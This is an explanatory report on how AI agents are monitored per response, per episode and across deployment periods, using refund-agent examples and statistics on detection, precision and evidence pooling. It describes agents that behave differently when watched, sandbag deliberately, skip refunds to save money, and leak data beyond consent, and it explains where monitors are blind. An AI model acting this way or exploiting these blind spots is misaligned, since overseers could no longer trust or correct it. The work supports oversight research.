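# Monitoring AI systems by response, by episode and by deployment period

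## What a monitor can look at: responses, episodes and deployment periods

Monitoring an AI system means watching what it does while people use it, or reading the records afterwards, to find behaviour that its operator does not want. Much of the recent work concerns agents, which are systems built on a language model that can write text and also act through tools, for example to run commands, send emails or move money. A monitor is anything that judges a system's behaviour. Each judgement covers a definite amount of behaviour, such as a single message or a month of use. That amount is called the unit of monitoring, and the choice of unit can determine whether a failure is visible.

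The simplest monitor is a fixed rule. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a list of tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads, and lets calls to them through without further checks, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A monitor can also be a trained classifier, which is a model that turns a piece of text into a label or a score. A general-purpose language model can do the same job if it is given written instructions. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) defines a monitor as a language model plus a prompt. This monitor reads the record of an agent's work and returns a suspicion score from 1 to 10.

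A monitor can also be a person, though people do badly when they have to approve many small things in a row. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one permission prompt per session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic ran the study, which favours its own product, and the testers had no code of their own at risk. Those caveats make it harder to explain why testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

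Once a monitor has a verdict, it can block an action, pause the work until a person has reviewed it, send an alert, or just make a record. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* covers monitors that step in while the agent works and either halt it or hand the matter to a human. Other monitors work offline, after the agent has acted, so they can prevent later acts but not the ones they find. According to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, AI companies have separate models read the records of their internal agents, and human reviewers then examine what those models flag.

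### The units, from smallest to largest

A *response* is one output of the system, either a message or a single action such as a tool call. An *episode* is one whole interaction, from the first instruction to the end of the task; papers on agents also call it a run or a trajectory. The *transcript* records an episode's messages, tool calls and results, and the model's written reasoning if the operator keeps it. A *deployment period* is a stretch of time over which someone looks at many episodes together, from either one user or the whole system.

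A hypothetical example shows what each unit adds. An online shop uses an agent to answer refund requests. The agent can look up orders, write to customers and refund money to a card. Under shop policy, it may refund up to $200 per return, and only a manager may issue larger refunds.

A monitor can check each response on its own, such as "pay $180 to the card on order 4471." This kind of monitor could catch a payment of $18,000 or an email containing a stranger's card number. It would have no reason to flag the $180 payment, because the amount is under the limit and the call is well formed.

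Reading the same response with what came before it may reveal a problem. If the order lookup earlier in the conversation showed a price of $40, the payment is $140 too high. If the customer had sent back a $540 coat and the agent had already paid $180 twice, this third payment completes a refund that only a manager may approve.

Looking at the whole episode lets a monitor see omissions. Suppose a customer returns a kettle, and the agent tells her the money is on its way, thanks her and closes the case without ever making the payment. No single message is objectionable, and the agent could still have made the payment until it closed the case. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes a similar failure in simulation, in which Claude Opus 4.6 agreed to refund an expired chocolate bar and then backed out.

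Omissions may be common. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "obligation" for a safety-critical step that an agent has to take, such as removing a secret key after legitimate use. Among runs by two models that produced working code on a set of coding tasks, an average of 51% left an obligation unfulfilled and 32% contained a forbidden action. The ratio between these figures is less reliable than the finding that both kinds of failure occur often, because a third model assigned the labels and the same software flaw can sometimes be described either as writing insecure code or as leaving out a security check.

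The next unit is all the episodes of one user. For example, one customer has reported five lost parcels in two months. Each story was plausible, and each refund was correct given the facts in its own conversation. Nobody can find the pattern without linking the customer's conversations.

The largest unit, the deployment period, covers every customer and can reveal the agent's habits. Suppose the shop finds that the agent accepts 80% of damage claims written in fluent English but only 60% of equally well documented claims written with mistakes. The agent gives a defensible reason for each refusal, so the pattern is visible only across many claims. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes a similar case in a business simulation. Across six runs, Claude Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. One unanswered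 email could be an oversight, but the totals make that explanation much less likely. In one run, Claude stated in its reasoning that ignoring refund emails would save money, so a monitor with access to that reasoning would not have needed the comparison. Such habits seem to be a general property of models. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) compared 345,667 agent runs and found stable behavioural patterns that belonged to the underlying model, after controlling for the task and the software around the model.

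### Reading scope and verdict scope

How much a monitor reads and how much its verdict covers are separate design choices, though they are easy to confuse. When the monitor flagged the third $180 payment, it had read the whole conversation, but its verdict covered only that payment.

Claude Code's "auto mode" works this way. As Anthropic describes it, the classifier evaluates one action at a time, before it runs, using the user's messages and the agent's tool calls from the session. If the agent writes a script that assembles a command and later runs the script, the classifier can therefore evaluate the assembled command. The designers deliberately remove the agent's own prose, so that the agent's arguments cannot sway the classifier toward approval, and tool results, where an attacker could have planted instructions. Without this information, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent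 looked up the name of a job it is about to cancel or made the name up.

Reading the session history can also introduce new errors. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something earlier in the session as consent. For example, a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

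Conversely, a monitor can give a verdict on a user's whole month while reading only one number per conversation. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the usual practice. Classifiers score each interaction separately, and the operator then calculates a violation rate for each user. The paper points out that a monitor that reads so little can miss harms visible only in aggregate, such as click farms. A monitor can also predict how an episode will end from its opening steps, as does PrefixGuard, a system cited in *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026).

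Here, the terms *response-level*, *episode-level* and *cross-episode monitoring* describe what a monitor's verdict covers. A response-level monitor gives a verdict on one response, however much it has read. An episode-level monitor gives a verdict on one episode, and a cross-episode monitor gives a verdict on several episodes that it compares or pools.

### Error rates, and why rare failures are hard

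The *detection rate* is the share of bad units that a monitor flags. (Some papers report the complement, which *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of language-model monitors, calls the "miss rate".) The *false-alarm rate* is the share of good units that the monitor flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged units that are bad, and it is the figure that matters most to whoever reads the alerts.

Precision depends heavily on how rare the failure is. Suppose 1 episode in 10,000 is bad, and a monitor detects 95% of bad episodes with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Over a million episodes:

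| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bad episodes | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Good episodes | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All episodes | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 95 divided by 10,094, or about 0.9%, so a reviewer would open more than a hundred flagged episodes for each real failure. Even a monitor that caught all 100 bad episodes would have a precision of only about 1%. To make half the alerts real, the designer would have to cut the false-alarm rate about a hundredfold, to roughly 1 in 10,500.

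Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked this out for computer security. He assumed a small network that writes a million log records a day and has two intrusions, each touching ten records. Even if a detector never misses, its false-alarm rate must be about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Research on plant control rooms also suggested to him that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its alerts are false.

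These rates can only be interpreted with their unit. Anthropic measured a false-alarm rate of 0.4% for the full auto-mode classifier on 10,000 real tool calls, and a miss rate of 17% on a small set of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorised. In a harmless session of 200 tool calls, a rate of 0.4% per call would produce 0.8 false alarms on average, and if the errors were independent, about 55% of such sessions would contain at least one. That would be far too high as a false-alarm rate per episode, but Anthropic can tolerate it because the agent usually only has to retry once after a false alarm, and nobody has to read a report.

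### Kinds of anomaly and kinds of failure

The problem of choosing a unit is older than AI agents. In their survey *Anomaly Detection*, Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar (2009) noted that mobile-phone fraud has no natural unit, since an analyst can group calls by hour, day, user or area. They also distinguished three kinds of anomaly.

A *point anomaly* is a single event that is unusual compared with all the others, such as a card payment far larger than the owner's normal spending. A *contextual anomaly* is unusual only in its setting. If someone spends $1,000 a week at Christmas and $100 a week otherwise, a $1,000 week is normal in December but anomalous in July. A *collective anomaly* is a group of events that is abnormal together, although each event may be normal alone. Chandola and colleagues give the example of a computer log in which a buffer overflow, a remote login and a file transfer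 follow one another, the usual trace of a break-in followed by data theft. Collective anomalies can occur only where events are related, as the responses in an episode are. Chandola and colleagues also observed that most research had dealt with simple anomalies, while the interesting anomalies in most applications were complex.

An anomaly is something rare, however, and a failure need not be. If the refund agent shortchanges every customer, shortchanging is its normal behaviour, and a detector that learned "normal" from the agent's own records would find nothing odd. It is more useful to sort failures by where the evidence lies:

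- In a *concentrated failure*, one response shows the fault clearly: the agent emails one customer another customer's card number.
- A *diffuse failure* leaves weak evidence in many responses and strong evidence in none. The agent might describe store credit a little more warmly than cash, in message after message.
- A *composed failure* consists of steps that are each acceptable and together are not, like the three $180 payments for the coat. The unpaid kettle refund also fits here, with the fault in a missing step.
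- A *comparative failure* exists only as a difference between two or more episodes. Two customers send the same photograph of the same damage, and only the one who writes well gets a refund.

*The Troy Moment* (2026), a study of agents facing impossible tasks, argues that composed failures may matter more as agents gain access to more tools and shared systems. This is a forecast, and the paper's experiments were simpler than the deployments the forecast covers.

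### What speaks for small units and for large ones

The best reason to judge single responses is that some actions cannot be undone. Partnership on AI lists financial transactions, deleted data and sent messages as examples. If the refund agent is about to pay a thief, a check before the payment can prevent a loss that a monthly review would find only afterwards.

A response-level flag also shows where the fault is. If a monitor flags a 200-step episode, someone still has to find the step that went wrong, which is hard enough to have become a research problem. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* presents AgentRx, a framework for finding that step. Its accuracy in locating the failure was 23.6 percentage points higher than that of prompting a language model.

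Monitoring small units also requires little stored data. A monitor that checks one response at a time can discard each one afterwards, whereas monitoring across episodes requires an archive, often of people's private conversations. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) notes that running its monitor on real logs would create data-protection duties, including honoring users' rights to see and delete their records.

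Small checks also usually take little compute. A rule needs almost none, while judging a long episode reliably may require a second agent with its own tools to inspect the results, which *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) describes as substantial added overhead. But the saving depends on how much text each check reads. A monitor that rereads the full history before each of 200 equally long steps reads about 100 times as much text as one that reads the finished transcript once, unless it can reuse its earlier work.

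A monitor that looks at larger units can use context, order and comparison. Context lets it distinguish a correct refund from an overpayment. Order matters because the same steps can be careful or reckless depending on their sequence. An agent that pays before checking that the coat has arrived, for example, defeats the purpose of the check. As episodes grow longer, more of the evidence lies in how steps relate to each other, and OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) concludes that checks on single actions are no longer enough for models that work alone for hours or days. Comparison requires at least two episodes, so the shop can discover that its agent treats fluent writers better only if it has kept the earlier cases.

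## What cannot be decided from a single transcript

A customer asks the shop's agent where she can collect her parcel, and the agent answers, "Mill Street." The answer is correct if she chose Mill Street when she ordered, but it leaks private data if the agent took it from another customer's record. The two transcripts can be identical, so a monitor that reads only the transcript can't tell these cases apart, however capable it is. Comparative failures like this, which a monitor detects by comparing episodes, are the best theoretical reason for looking at more than one episode. Most of the theory is older than language-model agents.

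### Rules about one run and rules about several

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) describes a computer system by the set of all the runs it can produce. An auditor can check many rules one run at a time, such as the paper's example that a program may not write to the network after reading from a file. A record of a read followed by a write proves a violation, although neither step is wrong alone. Similarly, the refund agent's three $180 payments for one coat together break the shop's policy, so a monitor needs the history of that episode, but no other episode, to catch them.

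Other rules, which Clarkson and Schneider call *hyperproperties*, apply to the set of runs as a whole. One example is "the average response time over all runs is under one second", which a system can satisfy even if a few runs are slow. A more important example is *noninterference*, a confidentiality rule that the actions of users with secret access must not affect what other users see. To judge one output by that rule, an auditor has to know what the output would have been in another run where those users acted differently.

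Clarkson and Schneider call a rule *k-safety* if k runs are always enough to prove a violation. In a deterministic system, two runs prove interference if they have the same public input but different secrets, and their public outputs differ. If a system stores a secret in five pieces and must never reveal all five, proving a violation may take five runs, each revealing one piece.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to AI agents. Its example is a scheduling assistant that may tell others when its user is free but not why she is busy. If two runs have the same free slots and differ only in the hidden reasons, the assistant must offer the same slot in both. Suppose it offers slot 10 when she has an ordinary meeting and slot 11 when she has a confidential interview. Each offer is harmless by itself, but anyone who knows the pattern can work out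 why she is busy.

A monitor that sees only one run cannot detect violations of a rule that forbids certain differences between runs. A run never differs from itself, so every run taken alone complies with the rule. A monitor that never flags a compliant run therefore never flags any run. This proof holds however the monitor works, so a stronger model would not help.

Of the five authorization concerns that Pandey and colleagues consider, only the one about hidden reasons inherently needs a second run. The others include staying within the user's task and within the user's consent. In 22 of 60 runs of one test, an agent built on the open model Qwen3-30B revealed more of a calendar in total than the user had agreed to, although each disclosure was allowed. A guard that compared each action with the purpose of the task still let this happen in 20 of 60 runs. A guard that kept a running total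 prevented it in all 60 runs and blocked none of the 120 harmless control runs. This second guard judged single actions and needed only a memory of the episode.

### Acting differently when watched, and failing on purpose

AI safety researchers worry about two other failures that appear only as a difference between runs. One is that a model might behave well only when it believes someone is watching. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) measured this as the share of monitored episodes in which a model obeyed company policy minus the share of unmonitored episodes in which it did. In one setting, the policy told a sales agent to push a paid plan on customers who needed only the free one. The model recommended the paid plan when monitored and the free plan otherwise, though an honest agent could have made either recommendation. Across three settings,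 reinforcement learning on monitored episodes widened the gap from 1–18 percentage points to 43–95.

Still, a single transcript often contained evidence. In 92–100% of the monitored episodes in which the trained model complied, it treated oversight as a reason to comply in its written reasoning. But the researchers had deliberately given this model goals that conflict with such policies, and a control model without those goals mostly did not develop the gap. The study is therefore better evidence of how to measure the failure than of how common it is.

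A model can also notice a test without mentioning it. The developers of a model called Beam count how often it says it suspects it is being tested, and compare the rate in safety evaluations with the rate in real use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cautions that silence does not show that the model is unaware. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model because the model voiced this suspicion too often.

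Running more tests helps only if some of them trigger the hidden behaviour. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how many tests an evaluator would need. If one random test prompt in 10,000 triggers the behaviour, about 30,000 prompts give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the behaviour is common in deployment and almost absent from tests, the evaluator has to look at deployment.

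The other failure is *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. A wrong answer looks the same whether the model could not do better or chose not to. The usual proof of sandbagging is a better run by the same model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which investigators who relied mainly on transcripts and on trying different prompts did badly. The most effective method was to compare a model's scores before and after a little training on the task, but some models that were not sandbagging also improved and so appeared to be.

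Sandbagging may be an exception, because a score well below chance on a single multiple-choice test could expose it without a second run. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows this idea from clinical psychology, where examiners use such tests to catch patients who fake memory loss. Someone who knows nothing gets about 25 of 100 four-option questions right by guessing, so a score of 8 suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. In the pilot, researchers told small language models to underperform, but none of 12 experimental conditions produced a score significantly below chance, according to the follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026). One model instead kept choosing answers in the same position.

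### How much one transcript can reveal

These cases suggest that "undecidable from one transcript" is too simple a description. The answer "Mill Street" may hide a leak completely, but if the agent tells a customer that her pick-up point is "O+", the monitor can tell from that transcript alone that something is wrong. *The Oversight Gap*, a single-author preprint (Xu, 2026), quantifies how much one transcript can reveal.

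The measure of success is *balanced accuracy*, the average of the detection rate and the share of good transcripts that the monitor approves. Guessing gives 50%. The *total variation distance*, or TV, measures how much good and bad runs differ in the transcripts they produce. For any set of possible transcripts, a good run has some probability of producing a transcript in that set, and so does a bad run. TV is the largest difference between these two probabilities across all sets. It is 0 if good and bad runs produce the same transcripts equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same transcript.

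Xu's bound is that balanced accuracy is at most 1/2 + TV/2. The proof takes four steps:

1. Let A be the set of transcripts that the monitor approves. A good transcript falls in A with probability P₀(A), and a bad one with probability P₁(A).
2. The monitor approves a share P₀(A) of good transcripts and flags a share 1 − P₁(A) of bad ones.
3. The average of these two shares is 1/2 + [P₀(A) − P₁(A)]/2.
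4. The difference in square brackets cannot be larger than TV, because TV is the largest difference for any set.

A monitor reaches the limit if it approves exactly those transcripts that are more likely to come from a good run than from a bad one. Choosing at random among several rules cannot do better than using the best one. The bound also means the detection rate can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most TV. At TV = 0 the two rates are equal, so a monitor that catches 30% of leaks also flags 30% of harmless transcripts.

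This is a classical result in statistics, and Srivastava derives an equivalent one. Xu's contribution is to apply it to monitors. The result does not cover precision, because balanced accuracy gives good and bad transcripts equal weight however rare the bad ones are. In the earlier example with a million episodes, the monitor has a balanced accuracy of 97% but a precision of about 0.9%.

Xu builds test cases in which TV is known exactly. Suppose the shop has four pick-up points that are equally plausible for any customer. For each test, the experimenter draws two different ones at random and tosses a coin to decide which belongs to the customer and which to a stranger. A good run shows the customer's own and a leak shows the stranger's. Since each of the four is equally likely to appear in either case, TV is 0. A monitor that always flags "Mill Street" catches a quarter of the leaks and flags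 a quarter of the good transcripts, which is no better than guessing. To raise TV, the experimenter lets some leaks show a value of the wrong kind, such as a blood group:

| Value in the transcript | Good run | Leak, TV = 0 | Leak, TV = 0.4 | Leak, TV = 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Each of the four pick-up points | 25% | 25% | 15% | 0% |
| A value of the wrong kind | 0% | 0% | 40% | 100% |
| Best possible balanced accuracy | | 50% | 70% | 100% |

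At TV = 0.4, the best rule is to flag every value of the wrong kind. It catches 40% of leaks and correctly passes 100% of non-leaks, so its average accuracy across the two groups is 70%.

The *oversight gap* is the distance between this limit and what a monitor actually scores. Xu also divides the whole shortfall from 100% into three parts, which call for different remedies. Suppose 80% of the shop's leaks show a value of the wrong kind, so the limit is 90%. Half of those wrong values are warehouse codes that look like street names to anyone without the shop's list of pick-up points. A monitor without the list can recognise only 40% of leaks, which limits it to 70%. If it actually scores 60%, it falls short by 40 points:

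- 10 points are *irreducible*, because the evidence is not in the transcript.
- 20 points come from missing *knowledge*, and the list would recover them.
- 10 points are a failure of *utilisation*: the monitor had the evidence and the knowledge to use it, but did not.

Only the irreducible part requires evidence from outside the transcript.

### How well language models used the evidence

Xu tested nine language models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, on 40 scenarios in which a user asks for a piece of personal data. When no leak showed a value of the wrong kind (TV = 0), the models scored about 50%, as they had to. When every leak did (TV = 1), they averaged only 60.9% and the best reached 70%, while a 20-line program that checked whether the value belonged to the requested field scored 100%.

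Most of the loss came from the prompt rather than from seeing only one transcript. The original prompt asked the model to act as a privacy monitor and decide whether the session was safe to release, but didn't say what to look for. When Xu added an instruction to check that the value was of the right kind, the average for seven of the models rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, which closed 61% of the gap without a second transcript. At TV = 0, the same instruction made no difference.

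The settings may explain some of the rest. Xu limited each verdict to 40 tokens, roughly 30 words, so the models had little room to reason in writing before answering. The models were also much weaker than the best models of 2026. Xu found no sign that more capable models had smaller gaps, but with only nine models, only a very strong relationship would show. A current model with more room to reason might do much better at TV = 1, but neither change would help at TV = 0.

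An earlier version of the benchmark shows how hard it is to ensure that a transcript contains no evidence. Xu had written the pairs of values by hand, and two frontier language models certified all 40 scenarios as impossible to decide from one transcript. A simple statistical test then showed that the stranger's value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, so a monitor could beat chance by treating large values as suspect. Correcting this overturned three of Xu's findings. The corrected version draws the values at random, so TV = 0 can be proved. Xu reports the error, which counts in the paper's favour, but nobody appears to have repeated the experiments independently.

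### What a second run adds

If one transcript is not enough, an operator can send the same request again after changing the other customers' data. If the answer changes too, it may depend on data it should not depend on. Xu tested this kind of replay with and without an explicit rule: compare the two stated values, block if they differ, and approve if they match. The scores are average balanced accuracies at TV = 0:

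| What the monitor had | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---:|---:|
| One transcript | 50.5% | 50.4% (imagining the second run) |
| Two executed runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| One transcript and the customer's true value (six models) | 68.2% | 100% |

Telling a model to imagine the second run did not help. The imagined value matched the real one 1.2% of the time, while random guessing among the four values would have matched 25% of the time. Usually the model repeated the value it had already seen, concluded that the two values agreed, and approved the session. When it imagined a different value, the rule required it to block the session, but it seldom did. Thinking more about one transcript therefore cannot replace running the system again, at least when the transcript contains no evidence.

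The two executed runs did not help much either until the models had a rule for comparing them. With that rule, they only had to check whether two short values matched, so 90% is a modest score.

The bottom row of the table weakens the case for comparing episodes. A monitor that used the rule and could look up the customer's own pick-up point got every case right from a single transcript. In the shop, checking the order database would use fewer resources than a replay and be more accurate. Such a record exists for facts like an address, but not for what a model would have done if nobody had been watching.

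Pandey and colleagues provide some supporting evidence from newer models. They gave nine judges, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, runs in which the scheduling assistant offered different slots for hidden reasons. When the judges saw one action at a time, eight blocked nothing in 30 trials. The ninth, Kimi K2.6, blocked something in three trials, but also in one of 30 harmless trials. When the same models saw both runs together, eight caught the violation in all 30 trials and Llama 4 Maverick caught it in 17. Every pair contained a violation, so the test did not measure how often the judges would flag a harmless pair. The cases were again synthetic and came from only ten templates.

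A method that works for one property may not work for another. Xu repeated the experiment with *sycophancy*, agreeing with what the user already believes, by running each question again with the user taking the opposite side. With one transcript, the monitors performed at chance. With two runs and the rule, they averaged 83.9%, but individual models ranged from 50% to 100%, and GPT-4o did worse with the rule (89%) than without it (99%). Xu did not test sandbagging or behaviour under observation, and calls them analogies. A replay is also less convincing for these properties, because a model that recognises it as a test can behave well during it.

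Xu's test that comes closest to using real data involves a caching bug in a production server that could send one customer's stored data to another. Monitors were again near chance when given one transcript and above 90% when given two runs and the rule. But the main text and the appendix describe different set-ups and give slightly different figures, which weakens the evidence from this test.

### Random variation and the choice of what to compare

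Language models often answer the same question differently even when nothing relevant has changed. A single difference between two runs may therefore be due to chance, so the operator needs enough runs to compare frequencies. Xu proves that the number of runs needed grows as 1/ε², where ε is the size of the difference to be detected. This is because the random error in a frequency shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs.

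Suppose the agent grants half of all refund requests when it believes someone is watching, and 70% otherwise. A standard statistical test needs about 93 runs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the agent grants 52% instead of 70% when it doesn't believe it is being watched, the test needs about 9,800 runs in each condition. Replays may therefore be too few to detect subtle differences in behaviour, though an operator with millions of ordinary episodes might still detect them.

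Comparing responses also requires more runs when there are more possible responses. *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2013) proves that telling whether two unknown sources produce n possible responses with the same frequencies takes a number of samples proportional to the larger of n^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) and n^(1/2)/ε², where ε is the smallest difference the test must detect. In free text nearly every response is unique, so n is enormous. The practical solution is to compare one part of the response, such as the pick-up point, and ignore the wording.

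A few replays can detect most leaks. If a leaking agent shows one of the four pick-up points at random in each run, two runs agree by chance a quarter of the time, so comparing them detects 75% of leaks. With no false alarms, balanced accuracy is 87.5% for two runs and 99.2% for four. Xu's monitors scored 88.4% and 99.3%, even though the wording varied freely between runs.

The price is that the monitor sees leaks only where it looks. The agent may give the right pick-up point and mention a stranger's order in passing. Xu tested a narrow comparison, which covered only the requested value, and a broad one, which treated any difference as a leak:

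| Comparison | Leaks in the requested value | Leaks elsewhere in the response | False alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Narrow | 99.7% detected | 1.4% detected | 0.9% |
| Broad | 100.0% detected | 90.4% detected | 75.7% |

The narrow comparison missed 98.6% of leaks outside the part of the response it compared, and the broad one flagged three-quarters of clean traffic. Xu argues that better prompting cannot remove this trade-off. Suppose a response has 20 parts, any of which is equally likely to contain the leak, and each part varies harmlessly between runs 10% of the time. A monitor does best by comparing nine or ten parts, but its balanced accuracy is then only 59%. If harmless variation falls to 1% per part, it can compare all 20 and reach 91%. Comparing meanings instead of wording therefore helps, because it reduces harmless variation by counting "Mill Street" and "your Mill Street pick-up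 point" as the same answer. The calculation assumes that the parts vary independently, which is not true of real sentences.

The wrong comparison can also produce a convincing false alarm. Pandey and colleagues audited Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a scheduling assistant and at first found a statistically significant leak that persisted across repetitions. When they read the raw outputs, they saw that the model had offered identical slots in both conditions. Their software had counted an incidental difference in wording as a leak. After they corrected this, they found no leak in 80 runs.

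### Preventing the difference instead of detecting it

Pandey and colleagues see three ways to detect failures that exist only as differences between runs: accept false alarms and review them, compare samples afterwards, or compare runs as part of live monitoring. An operator can also try to prevent such failures by controlling what the agent knows. If the scheduling assistant receives only a list of free slots, it cannot reveal why the others are busy, and no monitor is needed to detect that difference between runs. However, the assistant also loses information it could have used well, for instance to avoid proposing a slot right after a difficult interview.

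*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) builds this kind of separation into a programming language for agents. The language tracks where each piece of data came from and restricts where it can go, and the paper proves a form of noninterference for every agent written in it. On a banking benchmark, the paper's agent resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. This approach protects data whose source the operator can label. Preventing a model from detecting that it is being monitored is harder, because it can pick up cues from the wording of a task or the tools it receives, as Mitrani Hadida and colleagues point out.

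## How evidence from many responses is added up

Even when a transcript contains all the evidence of a failure, that evidence may be spread over hundreds of responses, so a monitor needs a rule for combining their scores into one verdict. The simplest rule is to raise an alarm if any single response looks bad, but false alarms then accumulate over a long episode, as in the example of Claude Code's auto mode. If the false-alarm rate is 0.1% per response and errors are independent, a good run of 500 responses has about a 39% chance (1 − 0.999^500) of raising at least one false alarm. Reducing that chance to 1% would require a rate of about 1 in 50,000 per response, and a check that strict reacts only to glaring faults.

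### The highest score and the sum

Suppose a monitor scores each response, and the scores of good responses follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An episode has 400 responses with independent scores, and the designer accepts false alarms in 1% of good episodes. The designer can judge the episode by its highest score or by the sum of its scores.

For the highest score, the calculation goes as follows:

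1. If 99% of good episodes are to stay below the threshold, each response has to stay below it with probability 0.99^(1/400), or 99.9975%. For a normal distribution, that puts the threshold at 4.05.
2. Suppose the failure is diffuse and shifts every response by 0.2. A response now crosses the threshold if its random part exceeds 3.85, which has a probability of about 0.006%. The chance that at least one of 400 does so is about 2%.
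3. Suppose instead that the failure is concentrated and shifts one response by 6. That response crosses the threshold with a probability of about 97%.

For the sum:

1. The variances of independent scores add up, so the sum of 400 scores has a standard deviation of √400 = 20. A good episode exceeds 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time, which puts the threshold at 46.5.
2. The diffuse failure raises the average sum to 400 × 0.2 = 80. This is 1.67 standard deviations above the threshold, so the sum detects about 95% of such episodes.
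3. The concentrated failure raises the average sum only to 6, and the detection rate is about 2%.

| | Highest score | Sum | Both, each with half the false-alarm allowance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Every response shifted by 0.2 | 2% | 95% | 92% |
| One response shifted by 6 | 97% | 2% | 96% |

A designer who doesn't know which kind of failure to expect can run both tests, each with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. This keeps the total false-alarm rate at or below 1% and, as the last column shows, lowers detection by only a few percentage points.

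Summing works on diffuse failures, but only in long episodes, because the total shift grows in proportion to the number of responses while the noise grows with the square root of that number. With 25 responses, the same shift of 0.2 per response moves the sum by only one standard deviation, and the detection rate falls to about 9%.

Averaging the scores can hide how much evidence has built up. An average of 0.2 is strong evidence over 400 responses and almost none over four, but a fixed threshold on the average treats both cases the same. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, points out that under a weighted average, an attack that persists for 20 turns of a conversation scores the same as a single suspicious turn. Corll instead combines the highest score with a measure of how many turns were suspicious and how many kinds of suspicion they raised. This formula detected 90.8% of 588 attacks,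 with false alarms on 1.2% of 10,066 harmless conversations. But the attacks and the harmless conversations came from different datasets, so the formula may partly have picked up differences between the datasets.

### When the responses are not independent

The 95% figure depends on the responses being independent, which is doubtful when they come from one episode. If a customer writes about a stolen card, every response in that conversation may look a little more suspicious than usual, even if the agent does nothing wrong.

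Suppose any two scores in an episode have a correlation of 0.05, which would be hard to see in a plot. The variance of the sum rises from 400 to 8,380, because each of the 400 × 399 ordered pairs adds 0.05. The standard deviation rises from 20 to 91.5, and the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate rises from 46.5 to 213. A diffuse failure still raises the average sum only to 80, so the detection rate falls from 95% to about 7%. A designer who overlooks the correlation and keeps the old threshold will get false alarms in about 31% of good episodes.

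The *effective sample size* expresses this loss as the number of independent responses that would give the same amount of information. For n responses with the same correlation ρ between every pair, it is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). With n = 400 and ρ = 0.05, it is 400/20.95, or about 19. It cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 20 here, so an episode ten times as long would raise it only to about 19.9.

Adding responses from other episodes would help. If the correlation comes from something peculiar to each conversation, such as its topic, each new episode adds another 19 effective responses. Pooling ten episodes of the same misbehaving agent raises the detection rate from 7% to about 67%, and pooling 20 raises it to about 94%. This is a statistical reason to monitor across episodes even when no comparison between them is needed. The highest score doesn't benefit in this way, but such a weak correlation barely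 affects it, and it still detects about 97% of the concentrated failures.

Researchers can make the same mistake when they evaluate monitors. Corll (2026), in *Amplify, Don't Create*, warns against counting several runs of one task as separate evidence. One of his experiments had only three or four independent tasks, and he concludes that no number of repeated runs could make its result firm.

### Reaching a verdict while the episode is running

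A sum calculated at the end of an episode comes too late to stop a payment made during it. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed the *sequential probability ratio test*, which reassesses the evidence after every observation. The test needs two exact descriptions, one of good and one of bad behaviour. After each response, it divides the probability of the scores so far under the bad description by their probability under the good one. *Deception in Linear-Quadratic Control* (2026) gives the standard rule, which is to decide for "bad" if this ratio reaches an upper limit U, for "good" if it falls to a lower limit L, and otherwise to take another observation.

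In the example above, the good description has mean 0 and the bad one mean 0.2. A response with score s multiplies the ratio by e^(0.2s − 0.02), so a score of 1 raises it by about 20% and a score of 0 lowers it by 2%. For a false-alarm rate of 1% and a detection rate of 95%, Wald's approximation gives U = 0.95/0.01 = 95 and L = 0.05/0.99, or about 0.05. On average, the test reaches a decision after about 210 responses in a bad episode and about 145 in a good one. Summing the scores once at the end takes almost 400 responses for the same error rates. When both descriptions are exact, no other test with these error rates takes fewer responses on average.

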